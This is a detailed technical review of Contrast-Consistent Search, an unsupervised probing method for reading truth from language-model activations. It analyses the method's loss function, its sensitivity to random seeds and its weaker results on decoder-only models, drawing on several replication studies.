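The formula also casts doubt on the original paper's finding that CCS sometimes does well with a single contrast pair. With $N = 1$ there are no constraints, because a single vector minus its own mean is zero. If the means came from that one pair, the direction of the weights never changed during training, and the reported accuracy is that of an untrained probe. The experiment is evidence about CCS only if the means came from more data.

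Training on all the prompt templates for a dataset together, as Burns and colleagues normally do, reduces the problem. Nine separately centred templates give $9 \times 1{,}198 = 10{,}782$ constraints for 4,096 weights, so an arbitrary labelling usually has no exact solution. But all nine versions of a question contain the same text, so their activations are similar and many of the constraints nearly repeat each other, which makes them less protective than the same number of independent constraints. Using several templates also can't rule out a labelling based on something they all share, such as the question's topic. Farquhar and colleagues compared one template with several and found no major effect on accuracy.

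In practice, training favours some labellings over others. AdamW starts from a short random vector, and the fixed number of steps and the weight decay limit how far the weights can grow. A labelling that follows a strong pattern in the activations needs only modest weights, while an arbitrary one may need weights that the optimizer never reaches. This would explain why CCS often finds accurate probes even though the loss allows so many bad ones. It also means that the training loss is weak evidence of whether a probe is informative. A quick check is to train on random vectors with the same dimensions and number of pairs. If the loss gets close to zero there too, a low training loss on the real activations is not evidence that the probe is informative.

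### Arbitrary features satisfy the loss

Farquhar and colleagues prove a more general result, which doesn't depend on the number of pairs or dimensions. Let $h$ be any yes-or-no feature of a question, with the value 1 or 0. It could be whether the question has an even number of letters. Now define a probe by

$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q).$$

Putting this into the loss gives

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[h - (1 - (1-h))\right]^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0.$$

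The averaged prediction is $\tfrac12\left(h + (1 - (1-h))\right) = h$. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, so the probe's answer is "Yes", which happens to be right. "Is ice cold?" has 9, so the answer is "No". The loss is zero for both questions. A real probe's loss can only approach zero, because a sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1.

This probe has to give a high probability to "Yes" after an even question and to "No" after an odd one, so it must detect a combination of the answer word and whether the number of letters is even. If it detected only the even number of letters, and gave both halves of every even question a probability of 1, each of those pairs would have a loss of 2. Centring removes what all the "Yes" endings have in common, but not this combination. A linear probe can pick up the combination only if it lies along some direction in the model's activations.

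A second theorem covers imperfect probes. It shows that any probe can be changed to give any chosen set of answers without changing its loss. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the chosen one, the change replaces both of its probabilities with one minus their value. In the earlier cat example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The sum goes from 1.1 to 0.9, and both differ from 1 by 0.1. The symmetric confidence term takes the smallest of the same four numbers before and after the change: 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8. The loss therefore stays at 0.02, but the answer switches from "Yes" to "No".

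You can repeat this for any selection of questions without changing the total loss. If a truth-tracking probe has a loss of 0.02, there is also a probe with a loss of 0.02 for every other possible set of answers, so no loss threshold can distinguish the truth-tracking probe from the rest.

Burns and colleagues motivated CCS by arguing that truth has consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy. A defender of CCS could reply that this was always a claim about the features that models actually represent, and that a model is unlikely to have a direction for letter parity combined with the answer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the bad probes exist, and not that a linear probe can express them or that training finds them.

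The defence is reasonable when there is a lot of varied data. With 600 pairs and one template in 4,096 dimensions, it fails on the training questions because, by the counting argument, a linear probe can express nearly any labelling of them. Even with plenty of data, a model may well represent other features that satisfy the loss, and in experiments with distracting words some CCS probes learned the distractor. A low loss therefore doesn't establish that CCS has found truth, which has to be tested for each model, dataset and optimizer.

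Farquhar and colleagues also speculate that adding more consistency conditions won't solve the problem. A capable model can probably represent what other people believe, and those beliefs could satisfy the same conditions as the model's own knowledge. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) later tested existing and new techniques on datasets built around three realistic challenges in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, and no technique reliably performed well. They measured performance on those datasets, so their result supports the speculation only loosely.

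### High test loss with high accuracy

Loss on new questions should be more informative than training loss, because an arbitrary labelling of the training questions would not be expected to fit new ones. Roger measured the loss on new questions for UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using ten seeds and only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. This loss was sometimes above 0.2, which is worse than the loss from always outputting 0.4, yet the probes' accuracy was still high.

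The two halves of a pair have scores $m + \delta$ and $m - \delta$, where $m$ is the midpoint of the scores and $\delta$ is half their difference. The loss is low when $m$ is close to zero and $\delta$ is far from zero. The answer depends only on the sign of $\delta$. Training pushes $m$ towards zero on the training pairs, but nothing keeps it small on a new question.

Suppose that the correct answer to a test question is "Yes" and the probe gives scores of 9 and 4, so $m = 6.5$ and $\delta = 2.5$. The probabilities are 0.9999 and 0.982, so the probe rates both "Yes" and "No" as almost certainly true, and the pair's loss is 1.93, close to the maximum of 2. The averaged prediction is 0.509, just above 0.5, so the answer counts as correct. With scores of −4 and −9, the probe would rate both versions as false and the loss would be 0.96, but the answer would still count as correct. If these two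 kinds of pair are equally common and all other pairs have zero loss, one such pair in seven is enough to raise the average loss above 0.2.

Roger found this pattern in a re-run of the original paper's COPA example. On test questions, many averaged predictions were close to 0.5 because the probe had classified both answers as true or both as false. It usually gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, so most of the predictions were correct. Roger concluded that the probes had severely overfitted the training data. Removing the optimizer's weight decay made the test loss much worse and the accuracy somewhat lower. Roger recommended more data or stronger regularization. Burns replied that the loss was interesting but accuracy was considerably more important. That is fair when labels are available to measure accuracy, but a user of a label-free method may not have them.

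The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. On BoolQ, Fry and colleagues found that their probe on UnifiedQA's encoder gave more confident outputs than the one on its decoder, although the encoder probe did little better than guessing and the decoder probe was almost always right. They suggest no longer interpreting CCS outputs as probabilities. They also plotted activations from T5-base on the same dataset and found that the line where the probe outputs 0.5 didn't cleanly separate true texts from false ones. The line doesn't need to separate them, because only the difference within each pair affects the answer.

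This makes it risky to choose between sets of activations by loss. Burns and colleagues chose UnifiedQA's encoder over its decoder that way, which made little difference because the encoder averaged 82.1% accuracy and the decoder 81.0%. But when Fry and colleagues used five of the same ten datasets and the T5-Large version of UnifiedQA, the decoder was 14 points better on average. It makes sense to report the accuracy with the test loss and the share of test pairs in which both probabilities fall on the same side of 0.5. A test loss well below 0.2 is evidence that the probe has found some regularity that holds beyond the training questions, although the regularity may not be truth. A high test loss means that the probabilities are unreliable, but the answers may still be accurate.

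### What the confidence term does

Burns and colleagues added the confidence term to stop the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Schouten and Bloem tested whether that is what the term does. They trained probes on layer 16 of Llama-2-7b with both terms, with the confidence term alone and with the consistency term alone, using 30 seeds each. They used five datasets on which ordinary CCS does well. Three of these contain simple factual statements about comparisons, Spanish-English translations, and the countries that cities lie in. The table gives mean accuracies.

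| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| IMDB reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The method is named for contrast consistency, but removing the consistency term lowered accuracy by at most six points, while removing the confidence term lowered it by 26 to 35. Accuracies of 60% to 70% are similar to the averages for untrained probes in Fry and colleagues' experiments, though those experiments used different models and scoring.

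Schouten and Bloem then blocked both routes to an output of 0.5 directly. They fixed the length of the weight vector at one, so that it couldn't shrink to zero, and removed the dimensions in which the training data don't vary. If the confidence term only prevented the 0.5 solution, these changes should have made it unnecessary. But with the consistency term alone, accuracy stayed between 58% and 77% with either change or both, so the confidence term must have another effect.

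Their explanation is that it steers the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. Probabilities near 0 or 1 require scores far from zero, and a weight vector of fixed length can only produce such scores if it points in a direction along which the activations are spread out. With the symmetric term and no bias, a long enough vector in almost any direction would also make the probabilities extreme. But a high-variance direction needs a much shorter vector, so an optimizer with limited steps and weight decay can reach extreme probabilities more easily along it.

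They checked this by measuring how much of each probe's direction lies in the top principal components of the activations. On IMDB, probes trained with only the consistency term had almost none of their direction in these components. Probes trained with only the confidence term had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first principal component, compared with a typical value under 0.02 for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Probes trained with the full CCS loss had more of their direction in the top components than those trained with only the consistency term.

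The consistency term needs this help because it measures consistency in absolute terms. Consider two directions and the scores they give to one pair:

| Scores | Probabilities | Consistency term | Symmetric confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.505 and 0.5025 | 0.00006 | 0.245 |
| 5 and −4 | 0.993 and 0.018 | 0.00013 | 0.00004 |

The consistency term slightly favours the first direction, in which both scores are tiny and have the same sign. The second direction clearly separates the two halves of the pair, but its scores don't cancel perfectly. Schouten and Bloem argue for relative consistency, meaning that the sum of the two scores should be small compared with the scores themselves. The sum is 1.5 times the larger score in the first direction and a fifth of it in the second. The confidence term achieves this indirectly, by keeping the probe away from directions in which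 all the scores are small. But it also favours high variance whether or not the variance is related to truth, so they propose an eigenvalue method as a replacement.

The ablation doesn't prove that the consistency term is unnecessary. Its full-CCS accuracies match the results for the answer token, where the top principal component of the differences already classifies these five datasets with 87% to 100% accuracy, so favouring high-variance directions is bound to work well there. At the full stop after the answer, the top component gets only 51% on cities, 53% on Amazon reviews and 56% on comparisons. Full CCS has median accuracies of 98%, 93% and 92% on the same activations, so it must do more than find the direction of highest variance.

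## How much probes differ from one random start to another

Running CCS twice with the same code on the same activations can produce different probes, because training starts from random weights. The seed can change a probe's accuracy, direction and final loss, but these don't always change together. For example, two probes with very different directions can answer the same questions correctly, and a whole batch of seeds can produce probes that share one direction but have only about 50% accuracy.

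The original paper gives little information about how much probes vary across seeds. The deviations it reports with its accuracies, such as 3.2 points for the average of 71.2%, measure the spread across prompts. Burns and colleagues also kept only one run out of every ten.

### How the starting weights steer training

Different random starts can lead CCS to different probes because its loss isn't bowl-shaped. Logistic regression with labels does have a bowl-shaped loss, so every start leads to the same lowest value. A bowl-shaped loss can't be higher halfway between two points than it is at both ends, but the CCS loss can. With the symmetric confidence term, reversing the signs of all the weights and the bias leaves the loss unchanged. Halfway between a good probe and its reversed copy, the weights and bias are all zero and the loss is 0.25, which is higher than the loss of either probe.

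The equations also show how a start favours one outcome over another. Early in training the scores are small and the sigmoid is nearly a straight line, with $p \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{s}{4}$ for a score $s$. Write $u_i = \tilde\phi_i^+ - \tilde\phi_i^-$ for the difference within pair $i$. Putting this into the original loss, and dropping the squares of small scores, gives

$$L \approx \frac14 + \frac b4 - \frac{1}{8n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left|\theta^\top u_i\right|.$$

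Training therefore begins by widening the gap between the two halves of each pair. A gradient step adds to the weights a multiple of

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \operatorname{sign}(\theta^\top u_i)\,u_i,$$

which is the average difference vector after turning each pair round to fit the probe's current answer. In effect, the current answers serve as the labels for the next step, and the first set of answers comes from a random direction.

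Suppose that truth and sentiment contribute equally to the differences and are unrelated. A random start matches the truth on 52% of the questions and the sentiment on 60%. Training initially moves the probe towards each feature in proportion to how far the match is from 50%, so the movement towards sentiment is five times as large. A start with the two percentages swapped would move mainly towards truth. If truth outweighs everything else in the differences, nearly every start moves towards truth or its exact reverse, so different seeds give similar probes apart from this reversal. This approximation covers only the early steps, and AdamW rescales each entry of the gradient, but it predicts that probes from different seeds should disagree most on datasets with several competing features.

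### The spread in accuracy

Schouten and Bloem trained probes with 30 random seeds per dataset on layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. They report the results for the answer token both as a mean with a standard deviation and as a minimum, median and maximum. EntailmentBank is a collection of science explanations, and SNLI is a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Dataset | Mean ± standard deviation | Minimum | Median | Maximum |
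|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 99 ± 0 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 ± 0 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| IMDB reviews | 87 ± 0 | 86 | 87 | 88 |
| EntailmentBank | 79 ± 10 | 84 | 86 | 87 |
| SNLI | 71 ± 14 | 49 | 86 | 90 |
| COPA | 59 ± 6 | 51 | 55 | 68 |
| RTE | 54 ± 6 | 46 | 50 | 61 |

The seed makes no visible difference on cities and Amazon reviews, but on SNLI it can determine whether a probe is useful or no better than chance.

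The EntailmentBank figures in the two tables are inconsistent. Thirty numbers between 84 and 87 can't average 79, and their standard deviation can't be much more than 1.5. The IMDB figures at the full stop after the answer are also inconsistent, with 87 ± 7 in one table and a range of 87 to 89 in the other. Both tables supposedly cover 30 seeds, but they can't describe the same runs. Schouten and Bloem don't explain the change, though they may have retrained the probes or altered the procedure in between. Cities and Amazon are stable in both tables and SNLI is unstable in both, but the spread on EntailmentBank could be ten points or one.

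The standard deviation in the SNLI row can also mislead. The median is 86%, so half of the runs are at about that level or higher. If both tables describe similar runs, the other half must average about 56% to bring the mean down to 71%. That looks like two groups, one that works and one that mostly fails, with few runs near the mean. A reader who saw only "71 ± 14" might think that most runs land between 57% and 85%.

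Some of the minimum accuracies are below 50%, so Schouten and Bloem can't have chosen the better labelling on each test set. Doing so would have made the seeds look more alike than they are.

They trace the instability to datasets whose pairs differ in more than one way. On Amazon reviews, the two halves of each pair oppose each other mainly along one direction, while on SNLI the opposition is spread over many. COPA has two prominent directions, and the stronger one follows sentiment. For example, one question asks what happened after a host served dinner to his guests, and the options are that the guests were gracious or that they went hungry. The second direction picks the right answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best CCS seed. These results fit the prediction from the gradient, but the evidence is a correlation across nine datasets, and they didn't test whether removing the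 competing features made probes from different seeds more similar.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues deliberately added a competing feature by appending one of two random words to each film review. They then trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their starting weights. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter decoder-only model, the probes split into two groups, and a substantial number identified the appended word with 100% accuracy. Principal component analysis and k-means clustering on the same contrast pairs varied less from seed to seed.

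### The spread in direction

Fry and colleagues compared the directions of 20 CCS probes for each combination of dataset and model. Each cell below gives the average cosine similarity, followed by the test accuracy of the run with the lowest loss out of ten.

| Dataset | UnifiedQA encoder | UnifiedQA decoder | DeBERTa | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.93, 92% | 0.99, 93% | 0.94, 96% | 0.63, 62% |
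| Amazon | 0.96, 94% | 0.84, 94% | 0.95, 95% | 0.30, 60% |
| BoolQ | 0.81, 52% | 0.99, 98% | 0.78, 66% | 0.65, 51% |
| AG News | 0.51, 53% | 0.59, 59% | 0.70, 50% | 0.36, 53% |
| RTE | 0.97, 52% | 0.99, 72% | 0.95, 81% | 0.70, 51% |
| Mean cosine | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.53 |

(Treat the AG News cell for the decoder with caution. Fry and colleagues print 0.5924 for both the cosine and the accuracy, so one of them may be a copying error.)

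A cosine of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of 14 degrees, 0.84 to 33 degrees, 0.53 to 58 degrees and 0.30 to 73 degrees. On a sheet of paper, lines 73 degrees apart would hardly count as similar. But in a space with $d$ dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to a right angle, and the average size of their cosine, ignoring the sign, is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}.$$

That is 0.025 for 1,024 dimensions and 0.0125 for 4,096. Fry and colleagues' random vectors averaged 0.022. All the values they report are positive, so they evidently ignored the sign too.

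Even an average cosine of 0.30 is therefore far above chance. Fry and colleagues put the probability of two random directions in 1,024 dimensions reaching 0.63 at $10^{-237}$. The standard formula gives about $10^{-114}$, but the conclusion is the same. However, any two probes trained on the same data will probably share something, so exceeding chance is a very weak test. The average is more informative if we suppose that each probe consists of a part common to all seeds and a part of its own, and that the separate parts are at right angles. An average of 0.30 then means that the common part makes up 30% of each weight vector's squared length, and the other 70% depends on the seed.

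Agreement between seeds isn't evidence that the probes track the truth. On RTE with the UnifiedQA encoder, the cosine between seeds is 0.97, but accuracy is 52%, slightly below the average for untrained probes. A supervised probe gets 71% on the same activations, and its direction has a cosine of only 0.02 with the CCS probes, the same as a random vector. Nearly every seed converges on a similar direction that has very little to do with the right answers. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar result when they inserted the stated opinion of a character called Alice into each review. The CCS seeds agreed more, no longer splitting into two groups, but they predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

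Two probes can give the same answer to most questions even when the cosine between their directions is low. On Amazon reviews with DeBERTa, the top principal component of the differences gets 94% accuracy and CCS gets 95%, but the cosine between them is only 0.06. Since they are wrong on 6% and 5% of the questions, they must agree on at least 89%. Counting how often probes from two seeds give the same answer would measure agreement directly, and Fry and colleagues suggest this for future work.

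### Roughly the same direction, or highly variable?

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger ran ten seeds per dataset and concluded that CCS always finds roughly the same direction. EleutherAI says the effectiveness of CCS varies widely across runs, datasets and models, and warns that it may take many trials to get a probe that performs relatively well. EleutherAI gives no figures for individual seeds, so the two findings can't be compared directly.

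Part of the disagreement is about wording, because Roger was describing directions and counted a cosine of 0.4 as quite big, while EleutherAI was describing performance. But Roger also kept only datasets on which a supervised probe reaches at least 90% accuracy, which might have removed the unstable cases.

Fry and colleagues' results make it possible to test this. Of their 20 combinations of dataset and activations, the 11 that pass Roger's filter have an average cosine of 0.80, and the nine that fail average 0.75. That difference is much too small to explain the disagreement. It is small mainly because of AG News, where supervised probes get at least 94% with every set of activations but the cosines run from 0.36 to 0.70.

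Filtering by the accuracy of CCS itself works much better. In the seven cases where CCS reaches 90%, the average cosine is 0.94 and the lowest is 0.84. The other 13 average 0.69. Roger's conclusion is similarly restricted to datasets where the CCS probes are accurate, which are UnifiedQA's datasets and, for GPT-J, only IMDB. Both descriptions can therefore be right, since the seeds usually agree when CCS works well and EleutherAI's warning applies to the other cases. Someone without labels can't tell which case they are in, and they can't infer it from the cosine. On RTE, three sets of activations have cosines of 0.95 or more, with accuracies of 52%, 72% and 81%.

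Among the models, GPT-Neo has the lowest average cosine on all five datasets, and its most accurate CCS probe reaches only 62%.

### Recursive CCS and its 20 orthogonal probes

Varying the random seed shows which directions training happens to reach. To find out how many other good directions exist, Roger used recursive CCS, an idea from Nora Belrose. It trains the first probe in the ordinary way, then requires each later probe's direction to be at right angles to those of all earlier probes. Roger did this 20 times, and when the probes were trained on all the datasets together, accuracy fell only slightly from the first to the last. On UnifiedQA, accuracy was 92% for the first probe and 91% for the second.

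Roger concluded that at least 20 different directions are candidates for representing the model's beliefs. Combinations of these directions are often good candidates too, so picking the right one would take at least 20 bits of information, one for whether to include each direction. Burns and colleagues had hoped that a few bits would be enough.

In a reply, Burns agreed that CCS doesn't find a unique direction but doubted that the 20 directions differ in any way that matters. If true and false texts form two well-separated clusters in a space with many dimensions, many different planes will separate them and give the same answers. The accuracies support Burns's doubt, because probes that get 92% and 91% on the same questions must agree on at least 83% of them.

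A commenter gave an example of how this can happen. Suppose every entry of an activation equals the same quantity $X$ plus a little independent noise. A probe that uses only the first entry recovers $X$ almost perfectly, and so does a probe that uses only the second. The two probes have directions at right angles but capture nearly the same information.

Accuracy falls so slowly because removing a probe's direction only slightly shortens the vector $v$ that separates true from false texts. If the direction has a cosine of $c$ with $v$, removing it leaves $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of the length of $v$, which is 95% for $c = 0.3$. Removing twenty orthogonal probe directions, each with a cosine of 0.1, reduces the squared length of $v$ by a total of 20%, leaving 89% of its length.

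A stricter version would require the probes' scores to be uncorrelated, rather than their directions to be at right angles. The next probe $w$ would then have to satisfy $w^\top\Sigma\theta = 0$ rather than $w^\top\theta = 0$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $\theta$ is the first probe. If 20 probes stayed accurate under that condition, that would be much stronger evidence for many distinct truth-like features.

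### Removing the difference of the means

Roger also tried removing a single direction chosen with labels. Let $\Delta$ be the average activation of the true texts minus the average activation of the false ones, scaled to length one. The ablation replaces each activation $x$ with

$$\hat x = x - (\Delta^\top x)\,\Delta.$$

After this, both CCS and supervised probes dropped to around 50% accuracy. By contrast, removing the direction of the first CCS probe lowered accuracy by about one point. Roger concluded that a single direction contains all the linearly available information about truth, and that CCS doesn't find that direction.

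One commenter objected that this may be a fact about linear algebra rather than language models. They built artificial data with two separate dimensions that each predicted the label, removed the difference of the means, and found that no linear classifier did well afterwards. Roger agreed that the effect is not specific to neural networks.

A logistic-regression probe that reads one text at a time is guaranteed to collapse on the training data after this ablation. Each pair has one true and one false text, so with all weights at zero the probe gives every text a probability of 50%. The gradient of the loss there is proportional to the difference between the two class means, which the ablation has set to zero. Since the loss is convex, zero weights are the best possible fit. This would happen with any data, so the supervised probe's collapse doesn't show that a model stores truth in one direction.

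A linear classifier can be accurate even when the class means are equal. As Roger pointed out, a few extreme outliers can make the means equal while most points remain separable. Logistic regression would miss that separation.

Removing the CCS direction from a model's activations won't erase their information about truth. A commenter noted that CCS was never trained for that purpose, since a probe needs only one good copy of the information and doesn't have to use the others. Burns suggested using the CCS answers as labels, taking the difference between the mean activations of the two resulting groups, and checking whether that gives a better direction. This would need no human labels, but it would work only if the CCS answers were mostly right.

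### Keeping the run with the lowest loss

Burns and colleagues handle the random start by training ten times and keeping the run with the lowest loss. This protects well against runs that simply get stuck. If half of the runs reach an accurate solution with a low loss and the rest stall at a loss near 0.2, the chance that all ten stall is about one in a thousand. If only one run in ten succeeds, the chance of at least one success in ten runs is 65%.

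Keeping the probe with the lowest loss doesn't help when an unrelated feature gives as low a loss as truth does, which is always possible in principle. If the unrelated feature has a slightly lower loss, more restarts raise the chance of finding and keeping the wrong probe. Restarts also make no difference when every seed converges to the same wrong solution, as on RTE with the UnifiedQA encoder.

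How much the rule gains depends on how closely loss and accuracy go together across runs. If both are roughly normal and $r$ is the correlation between low loss and high accuracy, choosing the lowest loss of ten raises the expected accuracy by about

$$1.54\, r \times (\text{standard deviation of accuracy across seeds}).$$

With a standard deviation of 10 points, a correlation of 0.3 would add nearly 5 points, and a correlation of zero would add nothing. The formula is only a rough guide when the runs fall into two groups.

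The published replications don't establish what $r$ is. Farquhar and colleagues report the accuracy of all 50 seeds, and Schouten and Bloem summarize 30, but neither paper gives each run's loss alongside its accuracy. The indirect evidence isn't encouraging. Fry and colleagues used the ten-run rule throughout, so they kept the probes with the lowest loss, yet these did no better than untrained probes on GPT-Neo and much worse than untrained probes on AG News with DeBERTa. These cases show that the rule can fail badly, but not how often it beats picking a run at random.

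This also complicates EleutherAI's advice to run many trials. Many trials may well include a good probe, but without labels, the loss is the main way to recognize it. Using labels to pick the most accurate of ten runs would add about 1.54 standard deviations to the reported accuracy.

### How many seeds to run

Ten seeds are enough to notice a large spread but can miss a rare failure. If one run in ten fails, there is a 35% chance of seeing no failures with ten seeds and about a 4% chance with 30. Thirty is also a reasonable minimum for checking whether loss predicts accuracy, since a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be significant at the 5% level with 30 runs, compared with 0.63 with ten. When the runs fall into two groups, 50 or more give a better estimate of each group's size, and the extra runs take little compute.

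The data split, the centring and the order of the prompts should stay fixed while the seed varies. Otherwise the spread mixes several causes. For each dataset and layer, a replicator should report:

- the accuracy of every seed, as a plot or at least a minimum, median and maximum, with one stated rule for choosing the sign
- the average and lowest cosine between pairs of seeds, ignoring the sign, beside the value expected for random directions
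- the share of test questions on which pairs of seeds give the same answer, after aligning their signs
- the training and test loss of every seed, and the correlation of each with accuracy

If the final method keeps the run with the lowest loss out of ten, the spread in accuracy across single runs doesn't show how much the method's accuracy varies. To measure that, the replicator can draw many random groups of ten from the saved runs, select the lowest-loss run in each group, and report how much the accuracy of the selected runs varies. This requires more than ten saved runs, because ten runs make only one group, and 100 would be better than 30.

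## Results on decoder-only models compared with encoder models

GPT-Neo, whose probes agree least across seeds, and GPT-J, which had the lowest CCS accuracy in the original paper, are both decoder-only models. Results like these gave CCS a reputation for failing on autoregressive models. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger recommended UnifiedQA to anyone who wants clean results and added, "don't get too close to GPT models". The reputation comes largely from two models released in 2021, and neither set of experiments isolates the effect of the architecture. If the reputation is deserved, CCS has little practical use, because most current general-purpose language models are decoder-only.

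### Accuracy by model in the original paper

The supervised ceiling differs between models, so raw accuracies aren't directly comparable. The last column below divides CCS's margin above 50% by the supervised probe's margin above 50%.

| Model | Kind | Extra fine-tuning | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised ceiling | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | encoder-only | inference | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% | 41% |
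| DeBERTa | encoder-only | inference | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% | 79% |
| GPT-J | decoder-only | none | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% | 42% |
| T5 | encoder-decoder | none | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% | 62% |
| UnifiedQA | encoder-decoder | question answering | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% | 81% |

GPT-J, a decoder-only model, and RoBERTa, an encoder, both do badly compared with DeBERTa and UnifiedQA. The 0.4-point difference between GPT-J and RoBERTa is well within the sampling error. RoBERTa and DeBERTa have the same kind of architecture, and Burns and colleagues fine-tuned both on the same inference dataset and tested them on the same questions. Yet CCS recovers almost twice as much of the gap on DeBERTa as on RoBERTa, so something other than whether a model reads text in one direction or both must make a large difference.

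CCS's performance on GPT-J also looks better when compared with prompting. CCS beat calibrated zero-shot prompting by 5.7 points on GPT-J, 2.2 on DeBERTa and 1.7 on UnifiedQA, but did worse by 2.2 on RoBERTa.

Fine-tuning confounds the comparison further. GPT-J had none, while three of the other four models had extra training on tasks that involve judging or answering questions. UnifiedQA is a T5 model with further training on question answering, so comparing their two rows gives a rough idea of the effect of such training: the recovered share rises from 62% to 81%. But Burns and colleagues also tried DeBERTa without its inference fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, and CCS still reached 93.7%, compared with about 94% for the fine-tuned version. Amazon reviews are an easy dataset, and we can infer little from this result about RTE, which is an inference task and so close to what DeBERTa was fine-tuned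 on.

The fairest comparison for GPT-J is probably T5, although the original T5 release had some labelled tasks in its training mix. CCS is 9.8 points more accurate on T5. If it had recovered 62% of the gap on GPT-J, as it did on T5, it would have scored 67.5%. So about 4 of the 9.8 points come from GPT-J's lower ceiling, and about 6 come from CCS recovering a smaller share of the gap. CRC-TPC and the clustering variant CRC-BSS also recovered a smaller share on GPT-J, scoring 60.8% and 61.9%. CRC-TPC has no random start, so bad luck in training can't explain GPT-J's result.

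RoBERTa's accuracy also varies widely between tasks, despite its low average. Byun and Baker ran CCS on the large version of RoBERTa, after the same kind of inference fine-tuning, in a Stanford student project called *Filtering Out Unreliable Language Model Outputs Using Contrast-Consistent Search*. CCS reached 87.5% on IMDB, against 83.5% for zero-shot prompting, and 88.9% on Amazon reviews, against 79.4%. These figures may be slightly too high because they come from the "best-performing" of ten random starts, which could mean the one with the lowest loss or the one with the highest accuracy. Byun and Baker tested no decoder-only model, but their results show that a model with a 62% average over ten datasets can still do well on sentiment. An average that low on GPT-J therefore doesn't mean that CCS fails on every task there.

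### GPT-Neo, one dataset at a time

The other main piece of evidence comes from Fry and colleagues. On GPT-Neo's last layer, CCS (55.1%) did no better than untrained probes (56.0%). It recovered 20% of the gap between 50% and the supervised ceiling (75.8%), about half the share it recovered on GPT-J. The separate datasets give a more complicated picture:

| Dataset | Untrained probe | CCS | PCA on differences | Supervised ceiling |
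|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 55% | 62% | 74% | 82% |
| Amazon | 64% | 60% | 57% | 88% |
| BoolQ | 54% | 51% | 52% | 58% |
| AG News | 55% | 53% | 52% | 95% |
| RTE | 52% | 51% | 51% | 56% |

On BoolQ and RTE, even a probe trained with labels gets only 58% and 56% accuracy. CCS can only find answers that are linearly readable, so its scores on these datasets are better evidence about GPT-Neo, or about its last layer, than about the method.

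AG News is a real failure for CCS, since the supervised probe gets 95%. But CCS also fails there with DeBERTa and with both the encoder and decoder of UnifiedQA, where it scores between 50% and 59%, so the problem isn't specific to decoder-only models.

On the two review datasets, IMDB and Amazon, CCS gets 62% and 60% on GPT-Neo, compared with 92% to 96% on the other models, even though supervised probes show that the information is present. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that something goes wrong with CCS on a decoder-only model in particular. On IMDB, the loss or its optimization is part of the problem, because PCA finds a direction with 74% accuracy in the same activations. On Amazon, PCA does no better than CCS, and both score below the average untrained probe.

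### Attempts to improve CCS on GPT-J

Bashkansky and colleagues' 2023 workshop paper, which lists GPT-J among its keywords, investigates which factors contribute to the poor performance of contrast-consistent search (CCS) on autoregressive models. They report improving CCS on these models by replicating work by Nora Belrose and Alex Mallen. If a change to the method raises accuracy on such models, their architecture can't be the only cause of the poor performance.

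Belrose and Mallen also worked with Laurito and colleagues on CCS-Lib, but neither of the changes in its enhanced version of CCS is specific to decoder-only models, so we can't assume they are the improvement in question. Still, beating 61.7% on GPT-J with the enhanced version wouldn't show that the 2022 method works better on GPT-J than people thought. Showing that would require running the library's original version on the same activations.

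Bashkansky and colleagues also studied multi-shot context, where several worked examples come before the question. These examples could matter because, as Burns and colleagues note, CCS needs a model that can evaluate whether a text is true and that does so while processing it. GPT-J was trained to continue all sorts of text, much of it false, so it may not evaluate an answer unless the context makes that useful, as worked examples would.

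The original paper contains a crude test of this idea. The misleading prefix described earlier shows the model a question-and-answer format, though its content is nonsense. On GPT-J, the prefix raised calibrated zero-shot accuracy from 56.0% to 59.2%. The supervised ceiling rose by one point, and CCS accuracy went from 61.7% to 61.2%. A clearer format seems to have helped GPT-J's outputs without helping CCS. Worked examples with correct answers to questions from the same task could have a different effect.

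They also added early-exit baselines, following Halawi and colleagues. An early exit gets an answer by applying the model's final output step directly to an intermediate layer's activation, skipping the remaining layers. This is a sensible baseline because an intermediate layer can give better answers than the final layer. If an early exit from GPT-J got 62%, it would match CCS without any probe, and the probe's 5.7-point lead over ordinary prompting would no longer be a reason to use CCS. Reports of CCS on a middle layer should include the early exit from the same layer.

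### Why decoder-only models might do worse

An encoder can compare the question with the proposed answer at many positions and over many layers. A decoder-only model processes text from left to right, so only the answer token and the tokens after it can hold the result of that comparison. CCS might therefore have less information to use in a decoder-only model.

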